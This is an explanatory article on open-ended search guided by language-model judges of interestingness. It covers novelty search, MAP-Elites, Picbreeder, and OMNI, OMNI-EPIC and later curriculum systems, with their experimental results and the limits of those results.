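# Open-ended search guided by language-model judges of interestingness

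## Searching without a fixed objective, and why a judge is needed

Open-ended search methods are computer search methods meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no fixed target that would end the process. The idea developed in artificial life, a field whose researchers wanted programs that would keep inventing as natural evolution has. An ordinary search uses a number to measure progress towards its goal. Without a goal, an open-ended search needs another way to decide which results to keep and build on.

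Since about 2023, researchers have handed that decision to large language models. A generator, usually a language model itself, proposes new candidates such as tasks, stories, programs or research ideas. A judge, also a language model, rates each candidate as new, interesting or good, or rejects it. The alternative to a judge is an exact scorer, a program that measures candidates by a fixed rule, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The central question about these systems is how far the judge's opinion can replace the exact score. The reasons for wanting a judge are older than language models and begin with a simulated robot in a maze.

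### A goal that leads into dead ends

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) gave a robot a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and thrust. An algorithm called NEAT evolved this network. It started from a population of very simple networks, let the highest-scoring ones reproduce with random changes, and added nodes and connections over the generations.

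The experiment varied only how networks were scored. In the goal-directed version, a network scored higher the closer its robot was to the goal when time ran out. In the novelty version, a network scored higher the farther its robot stopped from where other robots had stopped. In a third version, the scores were random. A run succeeded when a robot finished within five units of the goal.

On the easier of two mazes, goal-directed search and novelty search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials (56,334 on average, against 18,274). On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and goal-directed search in 3. Random scoring succeeded in 4, so distance to the goal was no better a guide than chance on this maze.

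This happened because the hard maze has dead ends that run towards the goal and stop short of it. A robot at the end of one scores well because it is close to the goal, and almost any change that takes it back out lowers its score. The successful route first passes through regions that score much lower, so the algorithm kept discarding the networks that went there. Researchers call an objective deceptive when following it step by step leads away from the solution.

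The experimenters could have stopped dead ends from attracting the search by measuring distance along the corridors instead of straight-line distance to the goal, but computing that distance requires already knowing the way through. Lehman and Stanley argue that this difficulty is greater for ambitious problems, where nobody can list the intermediate steps in advance.

### How novelty search keeps score

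Novelty search needs a record of what the search has already found. It keeps an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared, and it compares each new candidate with the archive and the current population. The novelty score ρ of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The researcher chooses both k and the distance measure. In the maze, the measure was the squared straight-line distance between two stopping points. Suppose k is 2 and the only robots to compare against are three in the archive, which stopped at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (30, 20). A new robot that stops at (1, 1) has squared distances of 2, 2 and 1,202 from them. The two smallest average 2, so its novelty is 2. Another robot that stops at (30, 10) has squared distances of 1,000, 884 and 100, so its novelty is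 492, the average of 884 and 100. The second robot has a far better chance of reproducing. If its novelty exceeds a set threshold, it also enters the archive, which makes that part of the maze less novel for later robots.

The calculation does not refer to the goal. Novelty search still reaches it because the maze is finite and walled. Once robots have stopped in all the places that are easy to reach, the only new places are further along the corridors, and robots need better steering to get there.

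Novelty search also worked on a harder problem, a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. Over 50 runs, its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance travelled. Early robots all fall over. Rewarding distance favours the ones that fall furthest, which is a poor starting point for learning to walk, whereas novelty search also keeps robots that fall in new ways.

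These results still depend on a human decision about which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its closeness to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, robots at opposite ends of the maze could look identical.

### Keeping the best of every kind

Pure novelty search ignores quality. It scores a robot that walks steadily and one that staggers equally if both are new. Quality-diversity search takes quality into account by looking for the best candidate in each of many categories. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates the algorithm with an engineer who wants to design fast robots and see how speed varies with height and weight.

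1. The engineer divides height into ten bands and weight into ten bands, which gives a grid of 100 cells.
2. The program generates some random designs, simulates each one, and records its height, weight and speed. Each design goes into the cell for its height and weight. If two land in the same cell, only the faster one stays.
3. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy of the design in it.
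4. It simulates the copy and finds the cell where the copy belongs, which may be far from its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the faster design stays and the program discards the other.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until time or computing power runs out.

A slow design can stay in the grid if it is the fastest of its kind found so far. An altered copy of a tall, light robot may turn out short and heavy, and be faster than the short, heavy robot already in the grid. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which using designs from some cells to find designs for others gave better results in each cell than searching for that cell alone.

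MAP-Elites requires a way to measure performance and a set of features worth varying. Both are easy to supply for robots, since a simulator returns the speed and a formula or a scale gives the weight, but neither is easy to supply for poems or research ideas. A language model can score quality or sort candidates into categories without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Stepping stones, and what people found on Picbreeder

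*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) hypothesizes that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves", which is a reason for a search to keep candidates that are not yet good for anything. Such a candidate is a stepping stone if something better later grows out of it, whatever its own score. According to this hypothesis, the stepping stones towards a remarkable result often do not resemble it. Flatworms, for example, are among the ancestors of humans, but selecting for resemblance to humans would have eliminated them. The more ambitious the goal, the less useful its own measure of progress is for judging early steps. The search therefore uses novelty as a stand-in, keeping anything that behaves in a new way because it might be a stepping stone.

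The hypothesis owes much to Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* (2011). A small network generated each picture by computing a colour for every point from the point's position. Visitors saw 15 pictures and selected the ones they liked, and the program mated and mutated the networks behind those pictures to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture when they were satisfied with it, and others could then use it as a starting point, which the site called branching.

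Branching mattered because a person breeding pictures alone usually tires and gives up after 10 to 20 generations, too few to get far from random blobs. The site opened in August 2007 and had more than 7,500 published pictures three years later, 88% of them branched from an earlier one. An average session lasted about 20 generations, but the average published picture had about 151 generations behind it, spread over the sessions of its ancestors. The pictures included recognisable faces, animals and landscapes, although almost none of the possible networks draw anything recognisable.

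Stanley bred one of the best-known examples. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, he says he branched from another user's picture of an alien face, hoping for more alien faces. In one of the offspring, the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels, and he ended up with a car. He would never have chosen the alien if he had set out to breed a car. He reports similar histories for a teapot, a skull, a butterfly and a penguin.

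In a harder test, researchers took finished Picbreeder images and had the same kind of algorithm evolve towards each one by rewarding similarity to it. Stanley called the results after 30,000 generations "terrible". He adds that a better measure of similarity would have made the results worse, because the ancestors of the skull image do not look like a skull.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the maze results, because the car and the skull were successes picked out afterwards and Picbreeder had no comparison group of users working towards set targets. Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated pictures did not descend directly from top-rated parents, which supports keeping everything. But top-rated pictures had on average 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for pictures in general, so present quality was a useful sign of future quality, though not one to rely on alone.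 Researchers later ran controlled tests of whether keeping weaker candidates helps, using programs instead of pictures.

Picbreeder also differs from novelty search in that people, rather than a novelty formula, selected the pictures. They chose ones they found interesting for their own reasons. These users were not a broad sample of humanity, since the ten who published most accounted for more than half of the top-rated images. Picbreeder's success is thus evidence for using human judgment to guide search, at least as much as for searching without goals.

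### Defining open-endedness through an observer

If the results depended on human judgment, then a definition of open-ended search should include whoever is judging. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

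They define the two terms precisely through prediction. The observer uses everything it has seen up to time t to predict the item that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over chance.

- The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
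- The system is learnable if, for every T and any two earlier times t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given item easier to predict.

A television showing random static meets the second condition for a while and then fails the first. The observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that no frame is harder to predict than another. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the second condition fails. A system meets both conditions only if it keeps surprising its observer in ways the observer can learn from.

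Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but cannot learn from them, while a student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive. A superintelligent alien with a vast knowledge of flight may not be surprised by them at all. A system can also stop being open-ended to the same observer. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, an agent trained on a huge family of simulated tasks, remains open-ended to a human for about a month of training, after which its novelty levels off. They also count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could study. AlphaGo played only Go, where the rules determine who has won and so provide an exact score.

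Interest enters the definition only through the observer's choice of ℓ, which reflects the features of an item that the observer wants to predict. An observer who tracks a robot's stopping point to ten decimal places and one who tracks only whether it has learned to turn corners will disagree about the same run. The definition is exact once the observer has chosen ℓ, but it doesn't specify how to choose it. Hughes and colleagues do require the observer to fix ℓ before seeing the system, so that nobody can call a system open-ended by adjusting the measure afterwards.

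### Why formulas for novelty fail

A hand-written ℓ, or a hand-written distance for novelty search, can fail, as the hard maze shows. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search had solved the walled version almost every time, but with the same distance formula it now succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could earn a high score by leaving the maze at a slightly different angle from its predecessors, without learning anything about navigating corridors. Goal-directed search did no better, with 2 successes in 100, so the result doesn't support going back to fixed goals. It does suggest that novelty search's earlier success depended heavily on the walls, which had kept the robots' new behaviors inside the maze.

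Even inside the walls, the search could continue forever after reaching the goal by stopping at only slightly different points, because each would count as new. Lehman and Stanley concede that a person watching would find the outcome "underwhelming".

Measures of whole systems have a similar problem. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe statistics that Mark Bedau introduced in 1992 to measure how open-ended a simulated world is. One such world, Geb, met the test's highest standard, yet observers could see creatures learning to chase one another but little else of interest, and nothing close to the inventiveness of nature. Stanley and his colleagues suspect that how we appreciate innovation is partly subjective. Bicycle gears, for example, are an advance only where there are hills and people who want to climb them.

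A more careful formula can reward learning as well as novelty. Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, rules out hopeless tasks and ones the agent has already mastered, but not pointless ones. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is a new task that the agent can learn, but not one that people would care about.

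Zhang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people or programs start aiming at it. Distance between stopping points is a reasonable sign of a new skill as long as nothing is selecting for distance. Once a search selects for it over thousands of trials, it favors the easiest ways to produce distance, which are superficial changes such as a different angle, number or arrangement of forks. A researcher who notices can add a rule against that trick, and Lehman and Stanley themselves suggest combining novelty with a minimum standard that every candidate must meet. Such rules help where someone knows the domain well enough to write them, but an open-ended search is supposed to keep moving beyond familiar domains.

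### A judge trained on human writing

People can easily see that another arrangement of forks is boring, but few could define boredom in a way a program could use. Zhang and colleagues propose using language models to make such judgments. People constantly write about what they find interesting or dull, and language models have trained on enormous amounts of this writing, so they may have absorbed a sense of interest that nobody has managed to put into a formula. Zhang and colleagues' system, OMNI, uses a language model to choose which tasks an agent practises. Hughes and colleagues call this kind of component a "proxy observer" because it sits inside the system and steers it towards what a human outside would find novel and learnable. The model does the job that visitors did on Picbreeder, but without the fatigue that people feel after 20 generations.

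The proposal is plausible, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, human writing records what people have found interesting so far, while an open-ended search needs guidance about things nobody has yet described. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that current training methods leave models weakest at the edges of knowledge, where little text exists. Second, Goodhart's law applies to a judge's ratings as much as to a formula. If the judge overrates certain phrasings, a long search that selects on its ratings will tend to find them.

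An exact scorer can be accurate and still guide a search badly. In the hard maze, distance to the goal was measured correctly throughout, yet it led the search into dead ends. A proof checker accepts trivial theorems as readily as deep ones, and Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system working across all of mathematics may end up pursuing obscure theorems. But an exact scorer does settle whether a candidate meets its rule. Even novelty search, which ignored the goal when choosing parents, used an exact rule to detect success, which was that a robot had to stop within five units of the goal. Anyone can rerun that check and get the same answer, and a persuasive description of the robot's path can't change it. A language model's judgment that a story is original has no equivalent check. Another model may disagree, or the same model may change its answer when the question is reworded,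 and asking a model again does not show which answer was right.

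## OMNI: a language model chooses which tasks an agent practises

OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and adjusts its behaviour to succeed more often. To choose the next task, Zhang and colleagues use learning progress to find tasks the agent is currently getting better at, and a language model to remove the ones it labels boring.

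### Measuring learning progress

At regular intervals the program tests the agent on every task and makes the following calculation for each one.

1. It corrects for luck. If the agent succeeds at rate s and an agent acting at random succeeds at rate r, the corrected rate is (s − r) / (1 − r).
2. It updates a fast-moving average, which becomes one tenth of the corrected rate plus nine tenths of the average's previous value.
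3. It updates a slow-moving average, which becomes one tenth of the new fast average plus nine tenths of the slow average's previous value.
4. It passes both averages through the function f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)), which widens gaps between low success rates and narrows gaps between high ones.
5. It takes the difference between the two results and ignores the sign. This is the task's learning progress.

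Suppose the agent has always failed at a task that random actions never solve, but succeeds half the time in the latest test. The fast average rises from 0 to 0.05 and the slow one to 0.005. The function turns these into 0.32 and 0.04, so learning progress is 0.28. If the averages were 0.95 and 0.905, the raw gap would be the same, but learning progress would be less than 0.01 because the agent has nearly mastered the task. Learning progress is the absolute difference, so a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

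The program converts these values into sampling weights, so that the agent mostly practises the tasks with the highest learning progress.

### How the judge removes tasks

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, some of which are needed to make others. The judge was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its prompt described a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and listed some tasks the player does well. GPT-3 then labelled each of the other tasks as interesting or not.

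The program builds that list step by step. It first marks the task with the highest success rate as interesting, for instance collecting wood. It then prompts the model to pick out which remaining tasks are boring for a player who can do this, and the model labels "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and similar tasks as boring. Next, the program marks the remaining task with the highest success rate as interesting, perhaps placing a table, and prompts the model again with both tasks on the list. It continues until every task has a label. The prompt presents every task on the list as one the player does well, even when the agent can't yet do some of them, so the model's labels depend more on whether a task repeats something on the list than on whether this agent needs it.

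Finally, the program multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks started with equal weights, this would cut the boring tasks' share of practice from 86% to 0.6%.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues treated 15 Crafter tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, all numerical repeats such as collecting several pieces of wood or making several pickaxes. They also added 1,023 impossible tasks, which the program always recorded as failures. They trained agents for 100 million steps in each of 10 runs, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

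They ran a similar experiment in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". The experiment had 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions, and the judge was the newer GPT-4. The table gives the median number of tasks learned.

| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
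| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, all tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Uniform sampling did badly in Crafter because about 91% of the tasks it chose were impossible. Sampling by learning progress avoided these without a language model, which accounts for most of the improvement in the total. The language-model judge then kept the agent from practising repetitive tasks. OMNI's agents hardly practised the boring tasks, but they still learned more of them than agents guided by learning progress alone, roughly 68 against 46. An agent that can collect iron once can usually do it again, so the label "boring" was a good guide to which practice it could skip.

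The BabyAI gains were statistically clear but small in absolute terms. Average success over all 1,364 tasks was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone.

### Redundancy and interest

These experiments show that a language model can recognise redundant tasks and that removing them speeds up learning. They are weaker evidence that the model recognises what is interesting, because Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were boring and made those tasks redundant.

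The prompts also already contained much of the answer. One of the three worked examples given to GPT-3 described a player who collects wood well, and labelled collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting. The BabyAI prompt included examples that labelled recombinations of mastered instructions "not interesting".

Zhang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by comparing it with an oracle, a hand-written rule that always gave the classification they considered correct. In Crafter the rule accepted the 15 chosen tasks, and in BabyAI it accepted tasks with a single instruction. Agents trained with the model's labels did about as well as agents trained with the oracle's. Since the researchers wrote the oracle, this agreement shows that the model recovered their rule, but not that other people would have found the same tasks interesting.

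Further Crafter experiments help show what the language model added. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a program that converted each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and treated tasks in the same cluster as repeats. With numerical repeats, this simpler judge did as well as GPT-3. It fell behind GPT-3 when they added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A compound task has a longer and less familiar description than either of its parts, so its embedding may look new even though the agent has nothing new to learn. In shorter runs of 30 million steps, OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle.

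Synonyms caused more trouble. GPT-3 rejected "gather wood" once the agent could "collect wood", as most people would. That was wrong for this agent, which had no prior knowledge of language and had to learn the two instructions separately, so the oracle counted synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress alone and well short of the oracle's 389. Zhang and colleagues, who already knew the right answer, then added an explanation of the agent's limitation to the prompt, and the total rose to 393.

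These experiments tested the judge only lightly, because the task lists were fixed and no generator was searching for tasks that the judge would overrate. Zhang and colleagues expect such faults to appear once a system optimises against the model, in line with Goodhart's law, and suggest updating the model with human feedback.

### Letting the model invent the tasks

A fixed list of tasks cannot support endless learning, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-4 proposed tasks. The agent moved around a simulated kitchen in AI2-THOR, where it could pick up, open, slice or switch on objects. GPT-4 received lists of tasks the agent did well and tasks it could not yet do, but this time no worked examples. It then suggested three new tasks that should be learnable and interesting.

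For an agent that could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick anything up, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. It also wrote each task in code as a sequence of object states. The slicing task required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced. The simulator tracks the state of every object, so a program can check exactly whether the agent has completed the sequence.

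After a million steps, OMNI's agents had learned a median of 13 tasks, where a task now counted as learned at a 60% success rate. Agents guided by learning progress had learned 2, and those given uniformly sampled tasks had learned none. Both comparison groups received randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten successive states and were often too hard. OMNI's advantage may therefore come largely from GPT-4's ability to propose easy next steps. A further comparison group, with GPT-4 asked only for learnable tasks and not for interesting ones, would have separated the effect of learnability from that of interestingness.

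An exact check also helps only if it matches the instruction. For the comparison groups, GPT-4 translated random code into English, and one published example is mistranslated. The code checks for a knife in a pot, but the English instruction is to put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. An agent that followed the instruction would fail the check. OMNI-EPIC, a later system, has the language model write still more, including the simulated environments.

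### Choosing where to resume a search

A language model can also choose where an agent should resume exploring. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) builds on Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations an agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The original algorithm used hand-written rules to choose a situation, such as favouring rarely visited ones, and then acted at random. The new version uses GPT-4 to choose the situation and the actions, and to decide which discoveries to store.

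These problems had definite goals, so success could be measured without relying on the model's judgement. In a BabyAI task of putting one object next to another, the full system succeeded in 84% of runs. Choosing the stored situation at random reduced this to 48%, and choosing actions at random reduced it to 24%. In a text-based cooking game, the corresponding figures were 92%, 76% and 0%. The margins of error are wide because each setting had only 25 runs, but the drop from 84% to 48% in BabyAI is good evidence that the model's choice of starting points helped. Nobody had labelled the right choices beforehand, as they had in Crafter.

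Here GPT-4 looked for promising states, which the prompt described as likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states. This criterion is narrower than interestingness but still vague. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) calls it "ill-defined" and replaces it with an explicit breakdown of each state's value.

### What later work has made of the idea

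Research since 2025 has used newer models and has often asked them more specific questions than what is interesting. Some of it uses no judge of interest. OMNI repeatedly tests the agent on every task, which takes too much computation when there are tens of thousands of tasks. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success on any goal, so that practising one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. In a text world with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, it was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without groupings supplied by experts.

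Other systems also use a language model to set tasks. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team used its Gemini model both to set tasks for an agent in ASKA, a game it had never trained on, and to score videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. By Gemini's scoring, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed all of them. In a separate test of the full system, people instructed the agent through the game's sequence of technologies, and it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour. That progress is visible without Gemini's scores. But the researchers had told Gemini to concentrate on skills relevant to progress in the game, so they had already decided much of what counted as worthwhile. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) similarly prompts a model to watch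 a video of the agents and choose an "interesting" next task, but the prompt also includes rules for raising or lowering the difficulty according to their win rate.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, ask the model what a task will be useful for. Before training, it estimates how much learning each task would help with each other task. The main score for a task is then:

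learning progress × (the task's own importance + α × its expected benefit to other tasks)

The researcher sets α, which controls how much the later benefits count. The model also estimates which existing skills would show that the agent is ready for a task it has never completed, and the agent spends a share of its practice on tasks it seems ready for.

They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a successor to Crafter. When the agent had a single target to learn, the method reached average success rates of 79% on placing a furnace and 44% on reaching the dungeon, against 0% and 2% for learning progress alone. When all 256 goals counted equally, an ordinary agent learned somewhat faster with the method than with learning progress alone, but finished at about the same level. An agent that could reuse learned behaviours as subroutines finished with 31.3% average success, compared with 25.5% for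 learning progress alone. Each average comes from five runs, and results on the single targets varied widely between runs.

One target was to hold 64 pieces of wood. In some runs, the method reached it by first practising smaller amounts, the kind of numerical repeats that OMNI had classed as boring. Collecting more wood does little to broaden an agent's skills, but it does prepare the agent to collect 64 pieces. Whether a task is redundant therefore depends on what the agent is meant to learn later, which a purely general judgment of interest doesn't take into account.

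Researchers have also begun to test OMNI's premise that language models share people's sense of what is worth doing. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks invented by people with tasks invented by GPT-4o. The model's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract, yet people rated them as more fun and novel. People can therefore rate a model's individual tasks highly even when the range of tasks it proposes has large gaps.

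*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Players chose which of six potions to attempt and searched for the recipes by trial and error. People tended to explore gradually and then rehearse what they had learned. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B often repeated a potion they had already solved, so they did well during the game and much worse on a later test of all the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern, but its choices were less varied. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as human participants, made little difference overall.

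The models in this game chose goals for themselves, whereas OMNI's judge labels tasks for another learner, so the result does not directly contradict the Crafter findings. But repeating a solved task is the behaviour OMNI uses a language model to prevent. A model that can label repetition as boring when a prompt shows it how may still repeat tasks when it chooses freely.

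## OMNI-EPIC: a language model invents tasks and filters them for interest

OMNI's language model could choose or propose tasks only within worlds that people had already built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets language models create the worlds as well. The models describe a task and write the code for its environment, the reward that trains the agent, and the test of whether the agent has succeeded. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code".

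A program can describe anything a computer can simulate, so a system that writes tasks as code need never run out of them. But most of the tasks it could write would be trivial, repetitive or impossible, so it depends heavily on some way of choosing among them. Faldor and colleagues limited the first version to one physics simulator, PyBullet, and one robot, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. The robot can drive forwards and backwards, turn, jump and push objects, but it cannot pick them up or carry them.

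### One task from proposal to archive

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of the tasks its agents have attempted. Each entry holds the task's description, its code and a label of "learned" or "failed". In one run, the archive held two bridge tasks that agents could do, one with gaps in the bridge and one with five segments that moved up and down. The system then built a new bridge task from these two.

To create a new task, OMNI-EPIC picks a task at random from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of each task's description and code. The retrieved tasks go into a prompt for Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The prompt asks for a new task that the robot could learn and that is interesting, meaning novel, useful to people, or creative and surprising.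 One task Claude proposed was to cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments.

Claude then turned the description into Python code. The code sets two platforms 25 metres apart and joins them with a bridge of six segments, which rise and fall by a metre every two seconds. It rewards the robot for staying on the bridge and for getting closer to the far platform. A separate success check tests whether the robot has arrived. If the code crashes, OMNI-EPIC returns the error message to Claude for repair, and it discards the task after five failed repairs.

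Working code goes to a second judge, GPT-4o, which compares the new task with the ten most similar archive tasks and decides whether it is interesting. This check can catch repeats, since Claude's prompt includes only a handful of archive tasks. Faldor and colleagues liken the process to a researcher having an idea and then searching the literature to see if it is new. If GPT-4o judges the task uninteresting, the program drops it before any training.

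The rainbow bridge passed. Each task gets its own agent, which starts as a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task. For the rainbow bridge, that was the bridge with moving segments. The agent practises for 2 million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. This agent passed the success check, so the program stored the task as learned. When an agent fails, the model can revise the environment, for example by making it simpler, and training starts again. If the agent still fails, the program archives the task as failed, and it can influence later proposals. After one agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, the later platform tasks involved no pushing.

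In five repeats of a 25-task run, agents that started from a copy learned a median of 63% of the tasks, compared with 37% for agents that learned each task from scratch, although the margins of error overlap. The archive therefore supplied stepping stones, since agents reused skills from earlier tasks.

### What the system produced

To see where the proposals would lead, Faldor and colleagues ran the loop for 200 tasks without training any agents, assuming that an agent could learn every task. The run started from three simple tasks with no moving objects. Later tasks included kicking balls past moving obstacles, dodging balls fired from launchers, clearing tables in a busy restaurant and rescuing a person from a two-storey building.

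One of the worked code examples in the models' prompts already contained a boat that carries the robot across lava when the robot presses a button, so moving objects and buttons were not entirely new ideas. Some of the differences between tasks were also small. Faldor and colleagues point to a group of retrieval tasks as interesting variations on one theme. One takes place outdoors and another in connected rooms, which could require different skills. But they also list different time limits, three minutes in one task and five in another, and these are close to the numerical repeats that OMNI's judge rejected as boring.

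No agent attempted the 200 tasks, so the impossible ones stayed in. The generator's instructions rule out carrying and stacking, yet the restaurant task requires the robot to stack clean dishes, and another requires it to bring back a ball that is too heavy to push all the way. A third requires it to pick up 15 pieces of debris on a construction site and sort them into bins. The task's code makes each bin a solid block. It counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as delivered when the piece then touches the right block. A robot that can only push might therefore pass by leaving the debris beside the bins.

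Faldor and colleagues had the resources for only five short runs that included training. In the run they describe most fully, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected 1 task as uninteresting.

GPT-4o rejected only one of Claude's 23 proposals, probably because the proposals were already good or because GPT-4o was lenient. Its prompt makes leniency likely, because a task needs to be only one of five things: new, creative or surprising, fun to watch, suitably challenging, or useful. A close copy of an earlier task could pass as useful or fun. Since GPT-4o filtered out so little in this run, any effect of interestingness on the results came mainly through Claude's prompt.

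Faldor and colleagues also changed the generator's prompt in three ways and showed one run for each. When the program chose the example tasks at random instead of by similarity, agents learned 5 tasks. When it left out the failed tasks, agents learned 7, and Claude kept proposing tasks like the ones they had already failed. When the researchers asked only for interesting tasks, without mentioning what the robot could learn, agents learned none. In that last prompt they also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out learnability. Still, the result is consistent with OMNI, where most of the improvement came from information about what the agent could do.

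### Errors in the success checks

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the code that scores each task. The code applies its rule exactly, even when the rule doesn't match the task's description. The rainbow bridge task, for example, is described as done when the robot reaches the far platform, which is three metres wide, but the code requires the robot to come within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre. The code appears to use half the platform's thickness where half its width would have made sense.

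Other checks are too lenient. One task requires the robot to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the top of the wall. The check passes if the robot touches any part of the wall, so driving into it is enough. The reward has the same fault, so an agent trained on it could learn to ignore the box.

To measure how common such errors are, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot's attempts and the task descriptions. The viewers agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the videos the check had passed. In the run described above, the check passed 16 of the 22 tasks that agents attempted. For those 22, a viewer who always answered "success" would also have agreed with it 72.7% of the time. The study therefore gives only weak support to the checks, and it did not measure whether the tasks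 were interesting.

A much larger sample comes from *LegoEnv* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for language-model agents, with records and software tools in place of a robot. A teacher model attempted each of 4,662 environments eight times. In 1,324 of them (28%), no attempt passed the success check, even though the tasks read as reasonable. In 52% of these cases, the check wrongly required something that neither the request nor the rules had mentioned. In another 23%, the world lacked something the task needed or was inconsistent. The remaining 25% were sound but too hard for the teacher. About a fifth of all the environments therefore had a fault that stopped every attempt from passing. This count leaves out checks that were too easy to pass, like the one for the wall.

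In OMNI-EPIC, such errors affect later tasks and agents as well as the score. If a faulty check fails an agent that has done what the description requires, the task enters the archive as failed, and later prompts present it to Claude as something the robot cannot do. Claude may then avoid a whole type of task that the robot could learn. If a check is too lenient, the task enters the archive as learned, and later agents start from a copy of an agent that never acquired the skill.

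### Measuring variety without a judge

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without the judgment of interest. For the latter, they stopped asking Claude for interesting tasks and removed the second judge.

The first measure was the variety of tasks. The program turned each task's description and code into an embedding, compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, and divided the resulting space into a 50-by-50 grid. The score was the number of cells that contained at least one task. In long runs without training, OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than either reduced version, and coarser grids gave the same result. In short runs with training, OMNI-EPIC also filled more cells, but the differences were not always statistically significant.

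No language model decides whether a task counts here, so OMNI-EPIC could not score well just by producing tasks that a judge model rates highly. But the grid measures differences in text, so a task can land in a new cell because its description is longer or its code is structured differently. OMNI's compound tasks caused the same problem for an embedding. Compressing the embeddings to two dimensions can also put two quite different tasks in the same cell.

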